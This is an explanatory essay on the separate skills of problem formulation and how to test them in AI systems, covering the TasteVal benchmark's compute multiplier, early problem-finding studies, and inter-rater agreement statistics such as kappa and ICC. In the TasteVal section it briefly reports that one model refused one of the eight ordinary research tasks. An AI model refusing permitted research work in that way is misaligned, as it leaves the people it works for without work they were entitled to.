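# Testing the separate skills of problem formulation: choosing a question, scoping it, representing it, setting success criteria and knowing when to stop

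## What formulating a problem involves

Problem formulation is the work of turning a vague concern into a problem definite enough for someone to work on, and of revising that problem as the work proceeds. A city council worried about traffic, for example, still has to decide what to ask, how much of that to take on, in what terms to state it, what would count as an answer and when to give up. Psychologists have studied the skill since the 1960s, mostly under the name "problem finding". It has recently become a practical concern in artificial intelligence, because most tests of AI systems begin after the problem has been formulated. A mathematics benchmark contains questions with known answers, and a coding benchmark typically contains a program, a description of a fault and some tests to run. A high score on either shows that a system can solve problems other people have formulated, but does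 not measure whether it could have formulated them itself.

### What a finished task supplies

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, offer a compact notation for what such tests hand over. They write a conventional task as

$$Q = (P, R, G, T, V)$$

where $P$ is the problem, $R$ its representation, $G$ the goal, $T$ the available tools and $V$ the evaluator, meaning whatever decides if an answer is acceptable. Take a school exercise: how long is the side of a square garden of 50 square metres? The question is $P$, the equation $x^2 = 50$ is $R$, the goal is a positive value of $x$, the tool is a calculator and the evaluator is the answer key. Difficulty has nothing to do with it. Yang and colleagues put very hard tasks under the same formula, and also tasks whose solutions are new to the world. A task is well posed, in the sense that matters here, when someone has supplied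 its question, limits, representation and scoring rule in advance.

Now suppose nobody has. What remains is a partly understood world $\mathcal{W}$, whatever the investigator already knows, $\mathcal{K}_0$, and a set of constraints $\mathcal{B}$ on money, computing, safety and access. Yang and colleagues describe discovery as a process that starts from those three and ends in two products:

$$\Phi_{\text{disc}}: (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{K}_0, \mathcal{B}) \longrightarrow (\Delta\mathcal{K}, \Xi)$$

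Here $\Delta\mathcal{K}$ is the gain in knowledge, which counts only if evidence from outside the system supports it, and $\Xi$ is the record of how the investigation got there, including failed formulations. The problem, the representation and the evaluator no longer appear on the left-hand side. The investigator has to create them during the investigation and may change them later.

The paper proposes a framework and comes from a group that builds such systems. It presents two of the group's own: Zetema, a general design for automated research, and GALILEO, which couples the design of therapeutic molecules to laboratory experiments. The group has an interest in defining the category to include its own systems. The notation is still useful, and readers can use it without accepting the rest of the proposal.

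### Five parts, and a hospital

The work that remains when nobody has supplied the task divides into five parts:

1. Choosing a question: picking, from all that one could ask about a concern, the question most worth answering.
2. Scoping: fixing how much of the question to take on, given the time, data and skill available.
3. Choosing a representation: settling on the variables, notation or formal model in which to state the problem.
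4. Setting success criteria: writing down beforehand the rule for what would count as having solved it.
5. Deciding when to stop: judging that a line of work no longer deserves the effort, and abandoning it.

A hypothetical hospital wants fewer patients to return after discharge (all the figures below are invented). It could turn this wish into the question of which patients are likely to return, why they do, or whether a particular change, such as a phone call from a nurse two days after discharge, would prevent some of the returns. It could also ask whether the returns are bad at all, since some let a doctor catch a complication early. These questions call for different studies, and a good answer to one can be useless for another. For example, an accurate list of high-risk patients doesn't show that the hospital can do anything to keep them at home. The hospital picks the phone call question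 because it could act on the answer either way.

Next the hospital has to narrow the question. It decides to study heart failure patients on its own wards and to count returns within thirty days. Suppose it discharges 1,000 such patients a year and a fifth of them come back. A trial would need roughly 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly two years of discharges. Since a one-year trial on its own wards would be too small, the hospital has to decide whether to wait that long, bring in a second hospital, or accept that it will detect only a larger effect, and the sample-size calculation can't settle that choice.

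A simple statistical model for the trial is a logistic regression. If $p_i$ is the probability that patient $i$ returns within thirty days, then

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_i + \beta_2 S_i$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the hospital assigns the patient a call and 0 if not, and $S_i$ measures how ill the patient was at discharge. The answer sits in $\beta_1$: a negative value means that calls go with fewer returns, and if a lottery decides who gets a call, the hospital can credit the calls. But the model has a hole in it. A patient who dies at home on the sixth day never comes back, so the model counts that death as a good outcome. A model that follows each patient day by day, and treats death and return as competing events, can tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues state the general point: a fixed representation cannot express a variable that it omits.

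The hospital then needs to set a rule for success before the results come in. The rule could require that the 95% confidence interval for the difference in return rates lie entirely below zero and that deaths in the called group stay within a margin agreed in advance. It could also count a return to any hospital, because otherwise a patient who goes to the emergency room across town would be recorded as a success.

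It should also write down what would end the project. If nurses reach fewer than half of the patients in the first three months, the trial is no longer much of a test of phone calls. If the first hundred charts show that most returns come from illnesses unrelated to the heart, a call about heart medicine cannot do much, and the money should be spent elsewhere. The exact numbers are judgment calls, but they are easier to choose honestly before anyone has spent two years on the trial.

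Yang and colleagues also write the product of the early steps, a formulated problem, as $P = (O, \Omega, \ell, C, Y, Q)$. The six entries stand for the thing under study ($O$), how far the study reaches ($\Omega$), the scale at which it looks ($\ell$), the circumstances ($C$), what the investigator can observe ($Y$) and the relation still in doubt ($Q$). ($Q$ and $C$ have different meanings here than in the notation for the whole task and in the regression, where $C$ is the phone call.) For the hospital, $O$ would be discharged heart-failure patients, $\Omega$ its own wards, $\ell$ the single discharge, $C$ a call within two days, $Y$ returns and deaths within thirty days, and $Q$ the effect of the call on either.

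The five parts are kinds of decision that people revise together, and real projects seldom work through them in order as the example does. Suppose the charts show that many patients went home on a Friday afternoon and could not fill their prescriptions until Monday. The sensible question is now about the timing of discharge, which changes the scope, the model and the success criterion. The hospital has both abandoned a line of work and chosen a better question, and it would be hard to separate the two. The parts also overlap in the case of the patient who dies at home, where a flaw in the representation would have shown up as a flaw in the success criterion. Yang and colleagues say that their process is "not a fixed stage pipeline": several formulations can coexist, and evidence can send an investigation back to any earlier choice.

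Some AI systems already write formulations out in full. Gharat and Komiyama (2026), in *SGHA*, built one that reads a collection of papers, looks for patterns such as several methods failing under the same condition, and turns the gaps that survive checking into problem statements. Each statement lists variables, assumptions, an objective, success criteria and remaining ambiguities. Five language models from different companies graded the statements with a rubric that covered only formulation. On average, they rated the statements above those from a rival idea generator running on the same small model, except on scope control, where the rival did better. These grades are only the opinions of language models, but they fit the idea that a formulation can be good in one part and weaker in another.

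### Where the idea comes from

The most quoted remark on this subject comes from a popular physics book, *The Evolution of Physics*, in which Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld (1938) write that formulating a problem is "often more essential than its solution", which may take only mathematical or experimental skill. They make the remark after recounting Galileo's plan for measuring the speed of light. Two men with covered lanterns stand a mile apart. One uncovers his lantern, the other uncovers his as soon as he sees the light, and the first man times the delay. Galileo formulated the problem but had little chance of solving it this way, because the delay over a mile is about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

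Their story is less flattering to Galileo than the remark is. They are surprised that he did not think of replacing the second man with a mirror, which Fizeau used some 250 years later, and they point out that the measurement needed either planetary distances or far finer instruments. In the terms above, Galileo chose an excellent question but scoped it badly. The remark is the judgment of two physicists, who support it with historical examples, not measurements.

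Simon (1973), working in artificial intelligence, gave a more careful analysis of what makes a problem well posed. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* continues a discussion that Walter Reitman had begun some years earlier and lists six marks of a well-structured problem. There is a definite test for a proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and the states in between in some "problem space". That space can also represent the possible moves and any knowledge the solver might gain. If the problem involves acting on the real world, the representation predicts the effects accurately. All of this takes a feasible amount of computation.

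Hardly any problem meets all the requirements for being well structured. Even a search for a proof in formal logic can fail the fourth requirement, since a good prover may borrow an analogy from outside the original space. In chess the "best move" exists in principle, but a program has to use an approximate score for each position. Designing a house fails nearly all the requirements, because nobody can list in advance all the materials and structures an architect might consider, and the client's wishes leave most of the goal open. Simon concluded that the world contains no well-structured problems, "only ISPs [ill-structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers".

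In Simon's example, an architect works on one small piece of a design at a time, such as the heating system, while continually recalling new requirements from memory. Each piece is well structured, even though the problem as a whole is ill structured. Simon saw no need for a new kind of mental process to explain this. He granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards, but he rejected the view that all the real work lies in structuring. If it did, he argued, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone.

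About ten years before Simon's paper, the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi set out to observe formulation directly. They distinguished presented problems from discovered ones, as Kovar explains in *The Relationship of Perceptual-Cognitive, Affective and Bio-Social Factors to Artistic Success* (1983). Finding the area of a square with side 4 is a presented problem, which can be solved with a known formula. In a discovered problem, the person has to work out what the problem is.

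The researchers brought 31 students, one at a time, into a studio at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, each student chose from the same 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a gearshift and a glass prism, arranged their selection on a table and had an hour to draw it. (Csikszentmihalyi later remembered 30 objects.) The researchers recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely the student explored them and how unusual the chosen objects were. They also photographed the drawing every three minutes to see when its final structure appeared, as Csikszentmihalyi recalls in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014). About half of the students settled on a composition quickly and spent the hour drawing it. The others rearranged and restarted, some for as long as 50 minutes, and art experts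 rated their work as more original and more valuable.

Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. Those who had explored more were having more success as artists, and of the 11 who had explored least, 8 had left art. That is a striking result for a one-hour test, but the sample is tiny and the setting artificial. According to Kovar, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi cautioned that problem finding alone did not ensure success. Csikszentmihalyi writes that eighteen years after graduation, some of the most gifted students were selling real estate or remodeling houses. None of the women was known professionally as an artist, although they had outscored the men on the creativity tests. He came to think that measuring a person's creativity explains too little on its own, because a community of peers decides which work survives.

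Later research has found a modest link between problem finding and creativity. Abdulla (2016) pooled 40 studies for *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding and Creativity* and found a correlation of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32), which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The studies also conflict. Abdulla notes that Bouchard and Drauden, using a similar method in 1976, found a negative relationship between formulating and solving, where the Chicago team had found a positive one. There is also little research on problem finding. Abdulla's search of titles from 1950 to 2015 found 125 publications on it, compared with 16,848 on problem solving.

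Another limit of the art study is that it measured a whole style of working, so it cannot show which decisions made the drawings better. Its more lasting contribution may be the distinction between presented and discovered problems, which Csikszentmihalyi later used to criticize Simon's work. Simon had reported that his computer program, given the right information, could reproduce famous scientific discoveries in minutes. Csikszentmihalyi replied that the original scientists had to decide what the right information was, and that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one by supplying it. The same objection applies to any AI test that supplies all of $(P, R, G, T, V)$ and credits the system with discovery.

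### Other ways to divide the skill

Five parts is a choice, and other people have cut the same material differently. Yang and colleagues list seven capabilities: finding an unknown worth pursuing, forming it into a bounded and testable problem, constructing a representation, forming hypotheses, choosing interventions (experiments, simulations and the like), revising in the light of evidence, and improving at all of this from one project to the next. Researchers interested in automating AI research use a coarser division. They speak of "research taste", meaning good judgment about open-ended decisions with no obvious right answer, and split it into strategic taste, which picks the mountain to climb, and tactical taste, which picks the route. The three schemes line up only roughly:

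| Part | Nearest of the seven capabilities | Strategic or tactical taste |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Finding an unknown worth pursuing | Strategic |
| Scoping | Forming a bounded, testable problem | Some of each |
| Choosing a representation | Constructing a representation | Tactical |
| Setting success criteria | None of its own | Unclear |
| Deciding when to stop | None of its own | Tactical for a method, strategic for a question |

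The seven capabilities cover more than formulation. Thinking up hypotheses and running experiments belong mostly to solving, at least once the problem is fixed, and learning across projects is a different subject. None of the seven is specifically about setting success criteria or knowing when to stop. Yang and colleagues allow a system to revise its evaluator, and they treat ending a branch of work as an explicit action, with reasons such as an effect that fails to replicate or an uncertainty that no feasible experiment could resolve. But a single score for "revision" would mix these judgments with many others. The two kinds of taste match the way researchers talk, but they mix different judgments even more, since "tactical" covers nearly everything after the choice of question.

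Splitting problem formulation more finely may not matter much to someone building a research system, but it helps someone testing one, because a tester can check a scoring rule against solutions already known to be good or bad without first settling whether the question was worth asking. The finer split also makes it easier to see who did what. Yang and colleagues insist that if a human supplies the decisive reformulation, the record should credit the human and not the model. By the same reasoning, a system that receives a well-chosen question and a sound statistical model, and then writes a sensible success criterion, should get credit only for the criterion.

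## How one part can be tested on its own

Any test of a single part of problem formulation takes three steps:

1. Hold the other parts fixed, by supplying the same ones to everyone who takes the test.
2. Let the system decide only the part under test.
3. Mark the decision against something.

In the hospital example, a tester could test how well a system sets success criteria by supplying the phone-call question, the heart failure patients and a day-by-day model of returns and deaths. The system would write only the rule for declaring the calls a success. The tester could then mark the rule on a few thousand simulated trials. In some the calls work, in others they do nothing, and in the worst they persuade very sick patients to stay at home, where some die. The tester knows the right verdict on each trial, having built it, and can count how often the rule gets it wrong.

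When the tester holds the other parts fixed, the result can depend on how they were fixed. Suppose $V(d, f)$ is the value of the result when the system makes decision $d$ and the tester has fixed everything else at $f$. The test compares $V(d_A, f)$ with $V(d_B, f)$ for two systems A and B, and the system that does better at one $f$ can do worse at another. For example, a rule that ignores deaths does no harm in trials where nobody dies at home. The tester therefore needs a range of fixed situations, and even then the score holds only for situations like those.

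### Four kinds of mark

Tests differ most in what they mark the decision against. From strongest to weakest, the options are:

1. A direct check, meaning a fact that the tester can establish on the spot. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, run a scoring program on data that the tested model has never seen.
2. A later outcome, meaning a fact that arrives only after the decision. HindSight, a test by Bo Jiang that Jaffe and Sherburn describe, matches ideas generated by a model to high-impact papers that came out later.
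3. A proxy label, meaning a measurable stand-in for the quality of interest. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, ranked 38 papers by citations per month and compared a model's ranking with that one.
4. Expert opinion, meaning the verdict of people who know the field. For its TASTE test (2026), Anthropic asked AI safety researchers which of several proposals on the same question they preferred.

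The order is only rough. A later outcome depends partly on luck and on what other people chose to work on, so a good idea that nobody took up counts as a miss. HindSight also needs some measure of "high impact", which is itself a proxy. A direct check can be exact but narrow. For example, a score on hidden data can settle which of two training methods works better, but not whether either was worth improving. For some decisions there may be nothing better than opinion. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* defended collecting expert preferences, arguing that much of what people want from AI ultimately rests on human preferences.

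### TasteVal: one model proposes, another codes

TasteVal is the fullest worked example of the three steps. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They aim to measure the design and interpretation, and supply the problem themselves. Each task comes with its question, limits and scoring rule, so the test is closer to solving a problem than to formulating one. The tested model still makes many small decisions of the kind that formulation involves, such as what to ask next, how much computing to use on it and when to drop an idea.

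There are eight tasks, all on building and training AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another task that they did not use. In it, the participant gets a pool of about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average error when it predicts clean text it has not seen, with every language counting equally. The equal weighting matters because the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

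The tested model plays the "Researcher" and describes an experiment in words. A fixed second model, the "Coder" (Claude Opus 4.8), writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers. In the published sample, the Researcher starts by giving each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means going through the Zulu text between four and five times. The Coder follows the description without assessing whether so much repetition is wise. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing.

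Two other language models monitor the descriptions and reports. The first rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder. Its verdicts matched Jaffe and Sherburn's own on all 30 descriptions they compared. The second rejects reports that contain advice or reveal the hidden scores. Without these rules, a strong Coder could make up for a weak Researcher, and the test would measure their combined skill instead of the Researcher's.

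Each run can use one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, for up to 40 hours and must finish within 120 hours of real time. Only the chip's working time counts against the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using them up. It sees each submission's score on one dataset, but its final score comes from a second dataset that it never sees.

For comparison, 24 human experts directed the same Coder under the same budgets. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The scoring favors the humans, because the standard for each task is the best expert attempt (out of three on average), while a model's result is the average of six attempts.

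The experts also had to learn how much detail their descriptions needed, which the models mostly did not. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per run in the best expert runs, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals left out too much detail, and the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU hours. Rejected descriptions used no GPU time, so they probably didn't lower the scores much. Still, the design doesn't entirely separate judgment about experiments from the skill of writing a complete specification for a literal-minded programmer.

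### The compute multiplier

Scores on different tasks come in different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare participants by how much computing they needed. Take one run by a model and the best expert run on the same task, and let $s^*$ be the final score of whichever did worse. If $C(s^*)$ is the number of GPU hours that a run needed to reach that score, the compute multiplier is

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)}$$

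The weaker run counts as having used its whole budget. Suppose the expert finishes at a score of 1 after 40 hours, and the model passes 1 after 20 hours on its way to 1.5. Then $M = 40/20 = 2$, and the model is twice as efficient. If the model instead finishes at 0.6, which the expert passed after 10 hours, then $M = 10/40 = 0.25$. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a task with $M = 2$ cancels one with $M = 0.5$.

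The ratio works badly for models far from the expert's level. Any model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, however poor its result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4 as the yardstick for the oldest models and Claude Opus 5.0 for the newest. They convert the results into expert units using models that fall within the range of two yardsticks. This conversion adds some uncertainty, because the ratio between two yardsticks varies up to ninefold from task to task.

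They also report a "performance multiplier", which ignores the time taken. It rescales the final score so that a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1:

$$s = \frac{y - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

The model that finished at 1.5 in the example has a performance multiplier of 1.5 and a compute multiplier of 2.

### Faster, but only slightly better

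Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The best, Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing results on only the other seven gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25.

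Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 (1.72), GPT-6 Astra (1.60) and Claude Opus 5.0 (1.29), also came out ahead of the experts in the standard setup, but their intervals include 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend across models more than any single model's figure.

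The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no clear change of pace, and is only 1.14 for Opus 5.5.

These results are compatible if extra computing improves the score less and less as a run goes on. If each doubling of GPU time late in a run added 0.12 to the rescaled score, a model 2.3 times as efficient would be 1.2 doublings ahead and would finish about 0.14 above the expert, as Opus 5.5 did. The 0.12 is an illustration chosen to fit, not a measurement. The three-month doubling therefore describes how quickly models reach a given result, which matters a great deal to a laboratory that is short of chips. The slower trend is more useful for judging how good the final results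 are.

### Did splitting the roles distort the measurement?

A Researcher that never sees the code might miss things that a single agent would notice. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 4.8 both ways. Its compute multiplier was 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it did both jobs itself, a ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67. They found no distortion, but the interval is wide enough that they could have missed a moderate one.

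Although the scores were similar, the single agent carried out about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often and cost about half as much. It was also slightly more likely to chase random fluctuations in the visible score.

The check covers only one model, which was also the Coder, so the help it received was about as good as its own coding. The split is meant for models with good ideas and poor code, which ought to do better under it than alone. It would be worth running the same comparison on a few weaker coders to see whether they do.

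### What the design leaves out

Jaffe and Sherburn say the largest omission is picking problems worth solving. Every task also has a clean measure of progress that typically takes under ten minutes to score, and nobody has to coordinate with other researchers. A single chip is far below the scale of frontier work, where many experiments run in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn loosened some of these conditions in side experiments, for instance by withholding the metric or asking models to predict an experiment's score. They also looked at how often participants dropped an experiment midway, but they never let a model choose the problem.

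The tasks may not reward originality much either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 final submissions by how much was new in them. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a component not found in the literature. None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

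The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, with none invented, so this doesn't seem to be a shortcoming specific to AI. Perhaps 40 GPU hours is too little time for invention to succeed, or perhaps good recombination is enough to win. In either case, TasteVal can't distinguish a researcher who can invent something from one who can't.

### Whether to call it taste

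TasteVal measures an aspect of tactical taste and leaves out strategic taste, the choice of problem. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this by calling what they measure "experimental research taste". But they define it by its effect. A researcher who reaches the same score with half the computing "has twice the experimental taste", so their definition counts anything that saves GPU time as taste.

When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, at a 53% higher total cost. The interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no change. If the gain is real, the test does not distinguish good instincts from long deliberation.

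The other finding is about interpreting results, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of taste. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a result varied between runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant, yet Fable 5.1's estimated multiplier is well above 1. A model can evidently have a high multiplier and still be weak at one of the skills the multiplier is supposed to measure.

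The test has the advantage of measuring a definite quantity, the compute multiplier, which other people could try to measure again. Forecasts of AI progress had previously relied on expert guesses for it. "Experimental efficiency" would be a more accurate name and would not weaken the results.

The name given to a measurement affects the conclusions people draw from it. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better research taste can speed up AI research. In its simulations, the chance that improvements in taste alone would keep accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. This calculation assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the measured part. Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation, and an upper bound if the other parts improve more slowly.

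Some evidence from a different field suggests that ability at one part can differ from ability at another. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of American politics, each pairing an important question with a design that could answer it. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which question would teach more about American politics.

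GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's published designs only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten them. The graders still mostly preferred Snyder on the value of the questions. Judging by political science, it is risky to assume that models improve at choosing problems as fast as they improve at designing studies. Hall and Myers introduce the TasteVal trend as a trend in AI's ability to "self-direct research", but a test with assigned problems cannot show that much.

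Their own test has a weakness that TasteVal avoids. The models chose both the question and the design, and only the graders separated the two. A model could therefore earn a good mark for design by picking a small question with a clean natural experiment, but lose marks for the question's value because the question was small. Giving every model the same question would remove this problem for the design mark, but it would not help with the mark for the question, on which the human graders showed no consistent agreement.

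## How far experts agree, and the limit this sets on scores

When a tester marks a model's choice of question against expert opinion, the marks are only as reliable as that opinion. Experts in other fields also often disagree, as Hall and Myers's graders did. If two experts agree only two times in three, a model that agrees with one of them 65% of the time may be doing very well, or it may have learned to repeat their mistakes. To tell which, we need to know how to measure agreement and what score a perfect judge could expect.

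### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters independently give the same verdict. Machine learning has unusually good data on it. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report what happened to the 166 papers that both committees judged:

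| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74%. That sounds respectable, but each committee rejected about three papers in four, and two committees that did so by lottery would also agree most of the time. Their expected agreement is the chance that both accept plus the chance that both reject:

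$$p_e = \frac{43}{166}\cdot\frac{44}{166} + \frac{123}{166}\cdot\frac{122}{166} = 0.613$$

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$ and gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.741 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} = 0.33$$

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed, so the committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

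The public reacted mostly to a simpler figure, that Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers Committee 1 accepted. A second run of the process would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The figure is imprecise because it is based on so few accepted papers, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true overlap between 38% and a little over 60%.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same result. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% expected by chance, which makes kappa about 0.34. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (50.6%). These figures slightly overstate agreement because they count as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing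 early reviews. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

Many of the split decisions were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. In 48% of responses, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. In another 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the reviewer think the other committee had been right. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously.

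Kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}}$$

Cortes and Lawrence estimated these quantities for the 2014 reviews. After they adjusted for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, the variance that reviewers shared was 1.28 and the variance specific to one reviewer's view of one paper was 1.27. The ICC is therefore 1.28/2.55 = 0.50, so half of the variation in the adjusted scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

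Grant reviewers agree even less. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found ICCs between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. Averaging helps, at a rate given by the Spearman–Brown formula for the mean of $k$ reviews:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

At the funder with an ICC of 0.18, applications received about 4.6 reviews each, which gives their average scores a reliability of 0.50. Reaching 0.75, the conventional threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers, depending on the funder.

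Finding better reviewers may not resolve the disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues also found that hand-picked subject experts disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although they had predicted that the experts would agree more. Perhaps specialists notice more points on which informed people can differ.

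An ICC can also be low because the items are all alike. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest disagreements in points and the lowest ICC, because its applications mostly got similar scores. The same caution applies to a well-known experiment by Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, which restaged the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. However, the NIH had eventually funded all of these proposals, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers were therefore trying to distinguish good proposals from excellent ones, which is harder than spotting bad ones.

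These reviewers all had a full paper or a detailed application to read, but someone judging a formulation usually has much less. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 researchers review short proposals for research on language models. To measure agreement, they randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores separated them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024, another large conference. Si and colleagues think the most likely reason for the lower agreement is that reviewers of an idea have no experimental results to look at.

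### What a perfect judge would score

Suppose raters choose between two options, one of which really is better. Each rater picks the better one with probability $a$, and one rater's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Solving for $a$, and assuming that raters do better than chance, gives

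$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

If raters agree 68% of the time, the square root is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.80. A perfect judge matches a rater whenever the rater is right, so the agreement ceiling against a single rater's labels is 80%. The 68% is the score one fallible rater gets against another, and is easily mistaken for the ceiling.

More generally, a judge who is right with probability $c$ can expect a score of

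$$S = ca + (1-c)(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.80$, a model that scores 75% would be right about 92% of the time, well above the raters' 80%. A model that scores 60% would be right 67% of the time.

More raters raise the ceiling. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

A perfect judge would score 89.6% against such a majority, and 94.2% against a majority of five.

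The raters don't need to be equally skilled, but then their agreement no longer settles how good the labels are. If one rater writes the labels and is right with probability $a_1$, and another checks them and is right with probability $a_2$, then

$$(2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1) = 2A - 1$$

For example, two raters could agree 77% of the time if each is right 87% of the time. They could also agree that often if one is a labeler who is right 95% of the time and the other is a checker who is right 80%, in which case the ceiling on scores is 95%.

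### When errors are not independent

The derivation treats all items as equally hard. Suppose instead that every rater gets the easy half of the pairs right and guesses at random on the other half. Raters then agree on 75% of pairs, and the formula gives $a = 0.85$, but each rater is right only 75% of the time. A perfect judge would score 75%, and a majority of three would be no better than one rater.

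Shared bias is a bigger problem. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept papers by counting their references. The committees would agree perfectly, so both would be infallible according to the formula.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose that on 20% of pairs every rater prefers the worse proposal because it uses a fashionable technique, and that on the rest each rater is independently right 80% of the time. Two raters then agree on 74% of pairs, and the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But a perfect judge scores only 64%, because the labels are wrong on all of the first group and on a fifth of the rest. A model that shares the raters' bias towards the technique but is otherwise perfect scores 84%, which is 20 points higher even though it is the worse judge.

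Si and colleagues warned of this risk with AI reviewers. A language model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other and still rely on a superficial feature of the text. They call this "trading variance for bias", meaning that the verdicts become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

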